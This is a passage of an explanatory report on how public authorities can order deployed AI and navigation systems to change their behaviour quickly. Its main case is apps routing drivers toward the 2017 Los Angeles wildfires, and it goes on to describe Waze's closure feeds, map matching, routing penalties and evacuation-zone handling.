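# How public authorities can constrain deployed AI systems in real time, and what disaster routing shows about it

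## What it means to constrain a running system, and why wildfires raised the question

A deployed AI system is one that the public or paying customers already use, rather than one still in training or testing. Public authorities sometimes need such a system to behave differently within minutes. For example, they may need a navigation app to stop sending drivers down a particular street, or a fleet of driverless cars to leave a neighbourhood. The company that runs the system can usually make the change, but an official may not be able to get the company to make it in time and in the right place. Los Angeles faced this problem in December 2017.

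Two wildfires were burning in the city that week. The Creek fire, in the San Fernando Valley, burned more than 12,000 acres and forced people out of 2,500 homes, according to a Guardian report kept in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI. The Skirball fire was much smaller. The response began at 4:52 a.m. on Wednesday, December 6, and the fire burned 422 acres and destroyed six buildings but killed no one, according to the Los Angeles Fire Department's *Skirball Fire Update* (2017). But it burned beside Interstate 405, which carries up to 400,000 vehicles a day according to The New York Times' *Los Angeles Traffic Woes* (2017), and it closed every lane, as Wildfire Today's *The 405 opens after being closed by the Skirball Fire* (2017) reported. Thousands of drivers looked for another way through the hills, many of them using navigation apps.

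USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) reports that one Wednesday morning a reporter for the paper asked Waze, Google's navigation app, for directions to the Getty Center museum. The app suggested taking the back streets of Bel Air and turning onto Bellagio Road, which runs toward the fire. A police officer at that intersection was turning cars back, but the app showed neither the closure nor the fire. Another driver complained online that Waze had suggested a route through the fire to save him eight minutes.

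Early reports said the Los Angeles Police Department had told drivers not to use navigation apps at all, but a department spokesman told CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017) that the advice was to use them "with caution anywhere near the fires". On Thursday, Waze posted that it had worked with the city's transportation department and Waze's volunteer map editors to mark 110 road closures and 16 shelters, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017). The same day, its spokeswoman put the number of closed segments at about 150, in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2017). By Friday afternoon the count was about 443, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). Waze maintained that the process had "worked as efficiently as it could". That may be true of the process they had, but it can't be checked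 from the counts, because nobody published how many segments should have been closed at each hour.

On Friday, city councilman Paul Koretz filed a motion asking the council to have the fire and transportation departments report on efforts to stop apps from directing drivers into evacuated areas (Koretz, 2017). The motion then sat in committee. In June 2018 the board of the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) voted 22 to 0 to ask the city to take it up again. The apps again sent drivers to the wrong places during the later Getty and Palisades fires, according to ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic*.

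### Why an evacuated street looks like a fast one

A navigation app stores the road network as short segments joined at junctions. It keeps an estimate of the driving time for each segment and looks for the route with the shortest total time. Real products include other factors, such as a preference for main roads, but travel time has the most influence on the route.

Suppose a jammed main road takes 20 minutes, and a hill road beside it takes 14 on a normal weekday morning because other commuters use it too. If police then evacuate the neighbourhood, the hill road empties and its estimated time falls to 6 minutes, so its advantage over the main road grows from 6 minutes to 14. The calculation doesn't include smoke or flames, so the danger affects it only by removing traffic, which shortens the hill road's estimated time and favours that route.

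Koretz's motion describes the same mechanism: the apps recommended those streets "because the data indicated there was no traffic". KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), a local public radio report, called this explanation only possible, since the companies keep their algorithms secret, but it is hard to think of a better one. If it is right, the apps were not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, because the streets really were quick to drive. More accurate traffic data would have strengthened the recommendation, so the correction had to come from someone who knew why the streets were empty.

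Koretz told a news agency that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent a repeat, in remarks carried by the OC Register. This seems at best half right, because according to KPCC nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, and new code would have needed them. Software can calculate routes that avoid such a zone. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes an evacuation app whose routing engine takes a set of polygons (fire perimeters, evacuation areas, reported hazards) and returns only routes that cross none of them. If no such route exists, the user gets an emergency message instead. The app's developers built their own routing because the existing platforms they evaluated accepted places to visit but not areas to avoid. Google or Apple could presumably do more with their own systems than those platforms let outside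 developers do.

### The order and its channel

None of these accounts mentions an order to Waze, Google or Apple. The police addressed drivers, the transportation department supplied data, and the motion addressed two city departments. KPCC reported that another councilman, Paul Krekorian, had earlier tried without success to get Waze to drop some small streets in the area from its routing.

In this report, an order is an instruction that limits what a deployed system may do, where, and for how long. The issuing authority is the public body or official entitled to give the order, and the operator is the company that receives it, runs the system and can change the system's behaviour. The channel is the whole path from the official's decision to the changed behaviour, and back to the official with a confirmation. It has eight steps, and the December fires offer examples of most of them, usually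 of the step going badly.

1. **Notice the hazard.** For the Skirball fire this happened before five in the morning.
2. **Decide.** An official settles what to restrict. Deciding that residents must leave an area is not yet deciding that software must route around it, and in 2017 the city seems to have made only the first decision.
3. **Write the order.** Software needs segments, directions of travel, times and exceptions. The city wrote for human readers. LAPD's *Skirball Fire Evacuation Update* (2017) told people that Roscomare would open between Mulholland and Sunset for residents only, and that drivers on Bellagio could turn south but not north.
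4. **Authenticate it.** The operator checks that the order comes from the body it appears to come from. It also needs to check authorisation: whether that body may give this order for this area and purpose. Waze had a crude test for its ordinary users. One driver who tried to report the 405 closure found that the app would not let him, because he was not nearby.
5. **Deliver it.** The city's transportation department sent closures to Waze after several rounds of verification that began with officers in the field. It had no such arrangement with Google Maps, which picked up some alerts from Waze second-hand. A bystander whom CNET's *California wildfires* (2017) quoted wondered why the agencies didn't simply edit Waze's map themselves.
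6. **Apply it.** The operator changes the system, and routes computed from then on avoid the closed segments. Drivers already under way need a new route as well.
7. **Confirm it.** The authority learns that the change took effect. In 2017 the two sides could not agree even on the state of the map: Waze's spokeswoman said the police warning rested on Wednesday morning's information, while USA Today's reporter found no sign of fire on the suggested route on Thursday either.
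8. **Lift it.** Streets reopen unevenly. On Friday evening LAFD's *Skirball Fire Evacuation Update* (2017) sorted them into closed, open to residents only, and fully open, with parts of a single street, Linda Flora Drive, still shut. A map that knows only "open" and "closed" has no place for the middle group.

Alerts, product recalls and permit conditions are older instruments that resemble an order but work differently. An alert is addressed to people and changes no software. At 6:05 on the Wednesday morning, the City of Los Angeles Emergency Management Department (2017) told residents to pack their cars and park them facing out of the driveway. That was useful advice, but a driver could read it and still follow an app into the fire. A recall does change the product, normally permanently and everywhere, because the product has a defect. Waze's routing had no defect that a recall could remove,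 since the same code was presumably giving sensible directions in San Diego that morning. A regulator attaches permit conditions to a company's licence before anything has happened. They can require the company to keep a channel open and answer it within a set time, but they can't specify the street, because nobody knows yet where the fire will be.

### Who receives the order

The operators at issue in the December fires were navigation platforms. Koretz's motion lists Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps as the most widely used in Los Angeles. These platforms compute routes centrally, so one change to the map reaches every user who asks for a route afterwards. They also only advise. The driver can still see smoke, hear a police officer and turn round, which was the safeguard that worked on Bellagio Road.

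A 2017 Slate article noted that self-driving cars could inherit the same flaw, though it added that researchers were studying whether automated vehicles might speed up evacuations. Because a driverless car has no driver to warn, an authority has to reach the company or the car itself. The order may also have to cover vehicles already inside the area, as a geofencing directive does by instructing vehicles to keep out of a defined zone and clear it.

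Providers of AI models and agents are the newest kind of operator. A model answers requests, while an agent can browse, buy or send messages by itself, through accounts and tools that its user has given it. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can send email and make purchases on a user's behalf (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, so shutting a laptop does not necessarily stop it (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also reach emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). With no street to close, an order would have to name a model, a capability or a kind of action. The order that took two AI models offline in June 2026 named models.

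Such an order would affect many people if it applied to AI in general. In May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, according to *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). Polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos found that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

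Fewer people use agents, and the figures are less reliable. A survey of 7,675 US adults in June 2026 found 8% using agentic AI, which would be more than 20 million people. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, points out that the public relations firm behind the survey sells related services, did not disclose in its release how it had defined agents to respondents, and gave the figure as 7% in its own pitch email. The survey also predates both Muse and Dots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), which had taken a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Internal Meta data that The Information reviewed a few weeks after the launch showed a little over 4 million people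 using Muse in some way each week, and a little over 3 million giving it at least one prompt (*Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers, where it had previously required a $100 tier, and to users in Britain and the European Economic Area, so any count from the autumn is probably already low.

Because a handful of operators serve millions of users, one order could change a great deal at once, for better or worse. Can an authority limit many running systems within minutes, correctly and lawfully? Minutes are a demanding standard, since Waze said that on a normal day it would show such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. A limit can also be wrong by restricting too much as well as too little. Residents of an evacuated street still need a route out of it, and an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave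 its user worse off than one that finishes. As for lawfulness, Krekorian could ask Waze to take a street off its routes, but Waze could decline.

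## How a road closure travels from an agency to a navigation app

An agency that Waze has accepted as a partner can close a street in the app itself, which a councilman cannot do. The partnership programme, Waze for Cities, is free. Agencies send Waze closures and hazards, and Waze gives them its drivers' reports in return. Transportation departments, emergency services and road operators can apply, subject to Waze's review. Closures that partners submit also appear on Google Maps. Los Angeles had no such link in December 2017. Waze tells agencies that they need to share data only once but then advises sharing it on both apps "to be sure", so the link to Google Maps may still not be completely reliable.

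### Who enters what

Agencies that regularly have closures to report usually send a closure feed, a machine-readable file that lists their closed roads. The agency posts the file at a web address and registers the address with Waze. According to Waze's *Constructing a partner feed*, Waze staff check the format at the start, and software then fetches the file every few minutes. Staff don't have to review an individual closure unless something goes wrong with it.

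An agency without a feed can use the Waze Map Editor, a web tool that Waze's volunteers also use. According to Waze, an employee clicks a stretch of road and enters a description, a direction, a start and an end. For a large disruption, such as flooding in several tunnels, the employee can also draw a polygon around the affected area, attach the closures to it and name the agency in a "Provided by" field, according to Waze's *Inform drivers of large-scale unplanned disruptions*. An older Waze guide, *Using the Partner Portal to Access Data and Tools*, lists a separate Closure Tool, but Waze's current list has the map editor for that job. The editor can't change a closure that came from a feed, so an agency has to correct a mistake in the feed itself.

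Agencies can also email closures to Waze, either as a spreadsheet of streets, intersections and times or as a screenshot with the closed roads marked, but processing can take two business days. In a crisis, an agency that has official data but can't map it can email Waze's crisis team at a separate address, listed in Waze's *Create and Manage Crisis Events & Road Closures*.

Evacuation zones have a separate procedure because they cover an area rather than a street. The agency emails Waze a file containing one polygon, named exactly as the authority names the zone. Waze can hold the polygon in advance, and the agency activates it with a second email giving the name and the start and end times. Waze steers routes around zones that it received in advance, but for a polygon that arrives during the emergency it promises only to warn drivers whose destination lies inside. It lists the advance version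 as a pilot in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach, which are all on the hurricane coast. The list includes nowhere in California. In a later procedure, *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification*, Waze replaces the email with a form and asks for a link to the official source, which its staff use to confirm the zone.

Some local governments keep their closures in ArcGIS, mapping software from the company Esri. An employee draws the closed stretch and enters the reason, the direction, the lanes affected and the start and end times. The software fills in the street name, which the employee should check. According to Esri's *Road Closures FAQ*, the company's Community Maps programme merges the closures of all participating agencies every 15 minutes and passes them to mapping companies. Apple Maps and TomTom were the first to take them,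 and in July Esri announced in *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* (2026) that Google Maps and Waze would follow. Those two don't use the merged layer, so the agency must also join Waze for Cities and register its own layer there, after which one drawing can reach all four services.

For a single one-time closure, Google's *Make your geospatial data accessible and useful to everyone* also offers a direct upload to Google Maps.

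### One closure, field by field

Waze prefers feeds in its own format, CIFS, the Closure and Incident Feed Specification. Suppose a county closes the uphill side of Alder Canyon Road because of a wildfire and leaves the downhill side open so that residents can get out. The road, the coordinates and the fire are invented, but the record would look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "alder-2026-0417",
  "type": "ROAD_CLOSED",
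  "subtype": "ROAD_CLOSED_HAZARD",
  "polyline": "40.101250 -120.302410 40.102180 -120.302960 40.103340 -120.302730 40.104610 -120.303380",
  "street": "Alder Canyon Rd",
  "direction": "ONE_DIRECTION",
  "starttime": "2026-10-14T15:20:00-07:00",
  "endtime": "2026-10-15T06:00:00-07:00",
  "description": "Uphill closed: wildfire evacuation"
}
```

The identifier must be unique within the feed and stay the same for as long as the closure exists, presumably so that Waze can recognise a changed record as the same closure. The type matters most, because only one of the six types in Waze's *CIFS specification*, ROAD_CLOSED, closes a road to routing. If an employee files the fire under HAZARD, drivers see a pop-up, but Waze can still route them along the road. The subtype gives the reason, which for a closure can only be hazard, construction or event.

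The polyline is a list of latitude-longitude points that traces the closed stretch of road, here about 400 metres long. Waze uses the order of the points to determine which direction of traffic to close. This list runs uphill, so only the uphill side closes. If the employee had entered the same four points in reverse, Waze would have closed the residents' way out and kept sending cars towards the fire. Nothing in the format would catch that mistake, because both versions are valid records.

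The agency must give the street name and start time of each closure, and must not change the start time once the closure has begun. The end time, direction and description are "requested", and a description longer than 40 characters may not display properly. The agency can also add a schedule for recurring closures, such as a street that shuts every weekday morning.

CIFS has no field for who ordered the closure, under what power, how urgent it is, or who may still pass. The last of these would have mattered in Los Angeles, where several streets reopened only to residents. Esri's closure layer has an "accessallowed" field, but Waze's table for converting Esri's fields marks it "Ignored. Waze events impact all drivers." A county that wants to let only residents through can therefore only close the road to everyone in Waze or leave it open to everyone.

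Without a priority field, Waze needs its own rule for overlapping closures. Waze says closures from partners and volunteer map editors outrank drivers' reports, but a partner's closure does not outrank an editor's. If an agency closes a segment from 8:30 to 10:30 and an editor closes it from 9:00 to 10:00, the editor's closure takes over at 9:00 and the agency's resumes at 10:00. Drivers notice no change because the road stays closed throughout, but the agency's record does not control the closure between 9:00 and 10:00.

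### What other formats can carry

Agencies had formats for roadworks and emergencies before Waze asked them for closure data, and some of those formats can carry information that CIFS omits.

| Format | Reason | Priority | Legal force | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFS (Waze) | Hazard, construction or event, plus a short text | None | None | A line along one street |
| WZDx (US work zones) | Roadworks | None | None | A line or points along a road |
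| DATEX II (Europe) | A cause field, which the recommended closure profile omits | A temporary order can name the order it overrules | Advisory or mandatory, issuing authority, legal basis | Several methods, at the implementer's choice |
| Common Alerting Protocol | Type of event, plus free text | Urgency, severity, certainty | None | A polygon, a circle or an area code |

WZDx, the Work Zone Data Exchange, came out of a U.S. DOT initiative on data for automated vehicles, in which better work-zone data was one of the top needs. Its most useful addition lets an agency mark how sure it is of the information it publishes. Slides from U.S. DOT's *WZDx v3.0 Release Webinar* (2020) show that early versions labelled times and places as "estimated" or "verified", and *Schema Structure*, documentation from the vendor Rekor, describes a flag for a start position that a GPS device measured on site.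 In CIFS, a closure with an officer standing next to it looks the same as one planned last month. Wildfire closures aren't work zones, but in February 2023 ITS JPO, U.S. DOT's technology office, released a version of a related specification, TDx, with a feed for crashes, natural disasters, special events and weather.

Waze accepts WZDx feeds only if the agency fills in the "vehicle impact" field, which distinguishes a full closure from a closed lane. According to Waze's *Overview* of feed formats, it supports DATEX II only in part. This is unfortunate because DATEX II comes closest to carrying an actual order. *Full Road Closures*, documentation from the Netherlands' road-traffic data body, NDW, describes Dutch records that mark each closure as advisory or mandatory and track its status from "requested" through "approved" and "implemented" to "beingTerminated". The profile that DATEX II recommends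 for road closures omits the cause as not strictly necessary, so a platform may learn that a closure is binding but not why.

CEN (2025), the European standards body, went further in October 2025 with a specification for traffic regulations that software can interpret. A record can name the authority that issued an order and cite its legal basis. It has separate fields for the place and period stated in the order and those implemented on the ground, so a feed could show that an order took effect at noon and the barriers went up at 12:40. A separate class covers urgent safety measures that road operators take without a formal order, which is presumably how many emergency closures begin. Conditions on permits, vehicles and access could probably express "residents only" too. CEN has approved the specification provisionally, for an initial three years. Even if Waze comes to support all of DATEX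 II, it won't be able to represent most of this detail unless CIFS gains fields for it.

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), from the standards consortium OASIS, is a format for warnings sent to sirens, phones and broadcasters. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *CAP Alert Elements* defines "Extreme" severity as an extraordinary threat to life or property, and "Likely" as a probability of at least 50%. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* also distinguishes real alerts from exercises and tests, and allows digital signatures. A receiver can reply with "Ack", which confirms receipt and acceptance, or with "Error", which rejects the message and should explain why. CIFS has no equivalent of either reply.

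But CAP describes areas rather than the specific roads a navigation app needs. An evacuation polygon over Alder Canyon would cover both sides of the road, and the software would have to infer that cars may leave but not enter. A platform could read CAP messages and close every road inside the polygon, but that would be the platform's decision, and it could trap the people the alert was meant to evacuate.

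### Fitting the agency's line to the platform's roads

The county draws Alder Canyon Road on its own map. On Waze's map, the same road may lie a few metres to one side, have another name and be split into segments at different points. Map matching links the county's line to the corresponding Waze segments.

Waze doesn't publish its matching algorithm, but its *All the info on “Map problems” from Partner Feeds* lists the reasons a match can fail, so one can roughly reconstruct the tests. The software looks for road segments within 50 metres of the agency's points. It checks that traffic on them runs the right way, so a line heading west fails if the nearby segments head north. It compares street names and looks for a drivable path from the first point to the last. It then compares that path with the agency's line, and the match fails if any part of the line is more than 50 metres from the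 road.

Two points may be enough for a straight street, but on a winding canyon road, a line between two distant points cuts across the hillside and soon fails the 50-metre test. Waze asks for several points along each segment, and its *Road closure information* lists two-point lines as a frequent cause of failure. Road names are less of a problem because Waze accepts partial matches and alternatives, so "I-95S" and "JFK Memorial Highway" can both match the same road.

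The line marking a closure also can't be longer than 20 kilometres, form a loop or continue onto a street with a different name, and the matcher fails on routes that include a roundabout. These rules suit roadworks, which tend to occupy one stretch of one road. But to close an evacuated neighbourhood, the agency needs at least one record for every street, and two or more for a street that loops back on itself.

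A successful match can still close too much road, because Waze can only close whole segments. If the county's barrier stands halfway along a segment, the app closes all of it, including the part below the barrier, where the houses have not been evacuated.

When Waze can't match an agency's closure to roads on its map, the road stays open in the app and Waze lists the closure as a "map problem". A person, often a volunteer editor, then looks at the agency's line on the map and either selects the right segments and imports the closure or rejects it as incorrect data. Waze reminds editors that the data may be correct even if the street name differs from the one on the map. During a fire, the delay depends on how soon an editor reviews the closure.

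The DATEX II closure profile lets each implementer choose how to describe a location. A platform that takes feeds from several countries may therefore need to decode several methods before it can match closures to roads.

### What comes back to the agency

In exchange for closure data, a partner gets a feed of events in its own area, which Waze updates every two minutes. The feed contains drivers' reports of crashes and hazards, traffic jams that Waze calculates from the speed of users' phones, and slowdowns that are unusual for that day and hour. Control rooms can show these events on their own maps. Agencies also use the feed for less urgent work. Rio de Janeiro, for example, mapped potholes from 42,000 reports to plan its repairs.

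Each report comes with two scores. Reliability runs from 0 to 10 and depends partly on the reporter's record. A new report starts at 5. Confidence depends only on how other drivers react:

confidence = min((10 × comments + 10 × thumbs up − 10 × "not there") / 20, 5)

Seven thumbs up and one "not there" give a confidence of 3. Two "not there" reactions and no positive ones give −1, and Waze then removes the report from the feed and the public map.

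The arithmetic depends on passing drivers, and an evacuated street has few. A lack of reports from Alder Canyon could mean that the road is clear or that nobody is there to report a fallen tree. The feed also includes alerts from partners by default, so an agency may receive its own report back and count it as a second source. The Waze specification provides a setting that filters out partner alerts, but a control room may overlook it.

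An agency can check the status of its own closures, such as "Active" or "Suspended", in the Waze map editor. This is the closest thing the channel has to a confirmation step, but someone has to check manually. Waze's *Closure status in WME* says that finished closures stay visible in the editor for seven days unless they came from a feed. An agency that sends a feed should keep its own log if it wants to reconstruct an emergency afterwards.

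### When nobody reopens the road

If the county had left out the end time on October 14, Waze would have applied its 14-day default and kept Alder Canyon closed uphill until October 28. Esri's template requires an end time, and Esri tells agencies that don't know it to enter an estimate and keep updating it.

The county can reopen the road early by changing the end time or by deleting the record from its feed. The second method was obscure enough that a partner had to ask about it twice in the discussion under Waze's *Partner Feed Specs*. One reply guessed that the closure would stay on the map until its original end date, but another confirmed that it disappears when the record does. An employee who deletes a record by accident therefore removes the closure from the map. The guide *Creating a WZDx Feed* suggests the safer practice of keeping a finished event in the feed for at least an hour,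 with a verified end date, so that the receiver gets explicit confirmation that the work is over.

If the county forgets to lift a closure after the road reopens, Waze may correct the map based on traffic. It suspends a closure when a significant number of vehicles drive through it within a short time, and restores it when they stop. A forgotten closure on a main road probably won't last long, since local drivers will see that the barriers have gone and ignore the app. On a canyon road with a dozen houses, too few cars may pass to trigger the correction. The map editor also has an option to turn this check off. Waze intends it for roads beside carpool or service lanes, where phone locations are easy to misread. With that option on, a forgotten closure lasts until its end time.

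Setting the end time too early is more dangerous than setting it too late. The county guessed six in the morning. If the fire is still burning then and nobody has extended the closure, it expires, and Waze can send drivers up the canyon again.

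## What an official closure does to the route

After Waze matches a closure to its own roads, the closure still has to change the route Waze calculates. In the earlier example, a jammed main road and an evacuated hill road both lead from S to T. The main road takes 8 minutes to a junction M and 12 more to T. The hill road takes 2 minutes to a junction H and 4 more through the evacuated neighbourhood to T. A cross street between H and M takes 3 minutes.

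Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook way to find the quickest path, works outwards from the start and always settles the nearest junction it hasn't settled yet. It settles H at 2 minutes, then M at 5 by way of H, because the direct road to M takes 8. It settles T at 6, over the hill, so the driver gets the hill road. Commercial apps probably use a faster method to solve much the same problem.

The platform can apply an order in three ways. It can delete the segment from H to T, so that no route uses it. It can add a penalty to the segment, meaning extra minutes that make it look slower than it is. Or it can leave the calculation unchanged and show the driver a warning.

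Waze uses all three. Wazeopedia, the Waze community's wiki, describes penalties ranging from seconds to hours, for example on toll roads and on turns that nobody has confirmed. The server counts these penalties when it compares routes but leaves them out of the arrival time shown to the driver. A closure instead rules the segment out completely. Many other restrictions used to be only penalties, so editors who wanted to be certain of keeping traffic off a road had to disconnect it or delete it from the map.

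| Treatment of the hill segment | Cost of hill route (min) | Cost of best other route (min) | Route offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, or a warning only | 6 | 17 | Hill |
| Penalty of 10 minutes | 16 | 17 | Hill |
| Penalty of 15 minutes | 21 | 17 | Cross street, then main road |
| Penalty of 15 minutes, after the main road slows by 8 minutes beyond M | 21 | 25 | Hill |
| Deletion | No route | 17 | Cross street, then main road |

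The hill route is 11 minutes faster than the main road, so a 10-minute penalty still sends drivers through the danger area. With Waze's kind of penalty, they would see a six-minute trip and no sign of the danger. A 15-minute penalty keeps drivers off the hill only until the main road slows by another four minutes. Main roads slow down in an evacuation, so whoever sets the penalty has to guess how slow this one will get.

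Multiplying the segment's time, instead of adding to it, has a different weakness, which is that the penalty shrinks as the road empties. On a normal morning the hill segment takes 12 minutes, and doubling that to 24 is enough to keep drivers off it. After the evacuation it takes 4 minutes, which doubles to only 8, and the hill route is again the fastest at 10 minutes in total.

The driver's distance from the fire also matters. According to Waze's *Routing server*, Waze can use live speeds for only about the first 15 minutes of a trip on average, and it recalculates the route as the driver gets closer. Someone who sets out from an hour away could therefore start on a sensible route and later be switched to the hill road near the fire.

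A deleted segment stays out of the route regardless of traffic, but an agency can easily delete too much. Waze's map editor also lets an agency close a junction, and Waze warns that this blocks the cross streets too. If the county closed junction H as well as the hill segment, drivers could no longer use the cross street to avoid the 20-minute main road.

### Waze's evacuation zones

Waze's default route avoids an evacuation zone only if Waze had the zone's polygon in advance. Even then, the faster route through the zone is still listed as an alternative, and the driver can select it unless the roads are also marked closed. Waze doesn't explain how its software does this, but a very large penalty on routes through the zone would have the same effect.

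A polygon that arrives during the emergency triggers only a warning for drivers bound for the zone, who have to confirm or cancel their destination at the start of the trip. Waze acknowledges that it could route other drivers through the zone until the map is fully up to date, presumably once somebody has entered the closures street by street. Those drivers get no warning, since the alert is "strictly destination-based", according to Waze's newer instructions. During the Skirball fire, Waze offered one man a route through the fire that would save him eight minutes. He would get no alert today if the city had drawn the zone that morning and his destination lay beyond it.

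The newer instructions don't mention rerouting, and Waze likewise says in its 2026 overview of its crisis tools that evacuation zones work through alerts. The hurricane-coast pilot may have ended, or these pages may just leave it out.

Google Maps also relies on alerts, but it shows one when the driver selects a route that enters an area affected by a crisis. The alert therefore reaches people passing through, whom Waze's alert misses. It would be risky for Google to remove roads based on its own fire map, because Google warns that the fire outline on the map may be off by several miles.

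Blocking all navigation into a closed zone would deny routes to people who need to enter it. Asked about first responders, Waze says that it "does not block any navigation" and that a crew can pick the route through the zone from the list. Residents may need to enter too. In a Waze forum thread about closures from the Palisades fire, *Cannot Map Destination Due to Closures*, a user complained that the app would not give a route into Pacific Palisades, which was closed to the public but open to residents and essential workers. The user asked for a route with a pop-up saying that some roads were closed. One reply conceded that there was no easy solution.

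This is a good reason to let some people navigate into a zone, but not to offer everyone a shortcut across it. A commuter sees the same list of routes as a fire captain, and the evacuated road may well be the fastest. The argument also doesn't explain why a zone drawn during the fire leaves even the default route unchanged.

Waze already has a tool that could separate the two groups better. *Area*, its guide for map editors, describes restricted driving areas, which the app will not route through. If the destination is inside one, the app gives a route and notifies the driver of the restriction. An evacuation zone built this way would keep commuters out and still guide a fire crew to an address. It would not stop a sightseer who typed in an address there, and it would need a rule for residents whose trip starts inside. But it seems much better than only being able to mark a road closed or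 open.

### When traffic suspends the closure

Waze applies even a full official closure only while it matches the traffic data. Waze also takes closures from volunteer editors, its own staff, drivers, Google and software that detects closed roads automatically, and it keeps comparing all closures with vehicle movements.

Waze gives the example of a closure scheduled from 7 to 10 p.m. At 7:00 vehicles are still using the road, so the closure doesn't take effect. By 7:15 the traffic has stopped and the closure takes effect. At 8:30 vehicles appear, so Waze suspends the closure and can route drivers along the segment again. At 8:35, after five minutes without traffic, the closure resumes, and it ends at 10:00.

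The check is sensible for roadworks, since crews start late and finish early. It catches closures that someone forgot to remove, and it can suspend one that an employee entered on the wrong street.

An evacuation can produce the same traffic pattern for the opposite reason. Suppose the county closes a canyon road in both directions at three o'clock, just as it tells 300 households to leave. Their cars fill the road, so the software may hold the closure back, or suspend it if it was already live. The road then stays available for routing while people are fleeing along it, and the closure takes effect once they have gone. If Waze tests each direction separately, the outbound traffic may not affect the inbound closure. But residents driving back for children or pets, or fire crews with the app running, could still cause that closure to be suspended.

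An agency could turn off the traffic check for an evacuation, but the option is labelled "HOV/Service Road adjacent", and Waze tells agencies to use it only beside HOV lanes or service roads. An option labelled "official emergency closure" would be easier to find when a fire is approaching.

Automatic detection can also help the authority. If an editor deletes a closure that the software detected, and the software still finds no traffic there within a few minutes, it creates the closure again. The software might therefore mark a normally busy street as closed after police have emptied it, before anyone at city hall files a record. Detection probably works less well on a quiet hill road, where a few minutes without a car are normal.

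### If everyone gets the same detour

If the closure works and every driver gets the best remaining route, many of them will be sent down the same road, which may not have room for them all.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models a single approach road that splits into two routes. Some drivers follow an app and the rest stick to fixed preferences. Each route has a capacity, and the number of cars entering it per hour is the smaller of the number whose drivers want to enter and the number that fit.

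Some invented figures show what can go wrong. A short detour takes 5 minutes when empty and 8 when full, and can carry 600 cars an hour. A long one takes 12 minutes and can carry 1,800. If 2,000 cars arrive each hour, the two roads together can carry them all. But if 70% of the drivers follow an app that recommends the faster road, and everyone else takes the long one, 1,400 cars an hour head for the short detour. Only 600 of them can get through, so the queue grows by 800 cars an hour, while the long detour carries 600 and has room for 1,200 more.

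In the model, the app doesn't switch routes, because cars can enter the short road no faster than it can carry them. Its driving time therefore never rises above 8 minutes, which is still less than the other route's 12. The delay builds up on the approach, which both routes share, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Toso and colleagues prove that traffic in their model settles into a single stable equilibrium, in which some of it may be stuck at the entrance even though the network could carry it all. This becomes likely when many drivers use the app and most of them follow its directions. Real apps may do better because they can measure queues at a turn-off, but the problem can occur even when the data about the detour itself is accurate.

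Simulations of real cities show a milder concentration. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and counted the road segments used by at least one vehicle. The number rose slightly at low adoption, but at full adoption it fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome, depending on the service. The routes were based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so the simulated services could not steer drivers away from jams that their own routes had just caused. The effect on emissions was mixed, and in Milan some services still cut them by about a fifth at full adoption.

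Commuters can also learn over many mornings which detours jam. Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn (2011), in *Modelling Traveller Behaviour under Emergency Evacuation Conditions*, argue that evacuees have no such experience and react to the traffic in front of them without anticipating what comes next. Evidence about evacuations would therefore be more useful, but most of it comes from simulations.

In *Evacuee Route Choice Decisions in a Dynamic Hurricane Evacuation Context*, Robinson and Khattak (2012) simulated about 750,000 vehicles leaving the Hampton Roads region of Virginia. They closed one lane of a two-lane carriageway for an hour, which cut its capacity to 35% of normal, and compared evacuations with and without information about alternative routes. They tested this closure at two places, in more than 1,100 runs. A survey of more than 800 residents supplied the share of drivers who would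 divert.

| | Interstate 64 | US-460 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of the detour relative to the main road | About 80% | Less than 10% |
| Vehicles on the detour, without and with information | 741 and 4,444 | 529 and 1,255 |
| Longest queue duration, without and with information | 166 and 87 minutes | 195 and 190 minutes |
| Vehicles leaving the area, without and with information | 12,067 and 12,734 | 9,430 and 9,404 |

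On the interstate, information roughly halved how long the queue lasted (for the case without information, the paper's text gives 196 minutes instead of 166), but it got few additional people out because the road upstream was already full. On US-460, twice as many drivers took the detour and gained nothing, and their queues blocked side roads that emergency vehicles might have needed. Advice also had to come early because drivers already in the queue could not reach the exit.

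Live routing did much better in a wildfire simulation. In *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations*, Zhao and Wong (2021) simulated 12,621 vehicles leaving the Berkeley hills ahead of a fire modelled on the 1991 Oakland Hills fire. They varied the share of drivers whose routes updated with live traffic and recorded the peak number of vehicles inside the fire's edge.

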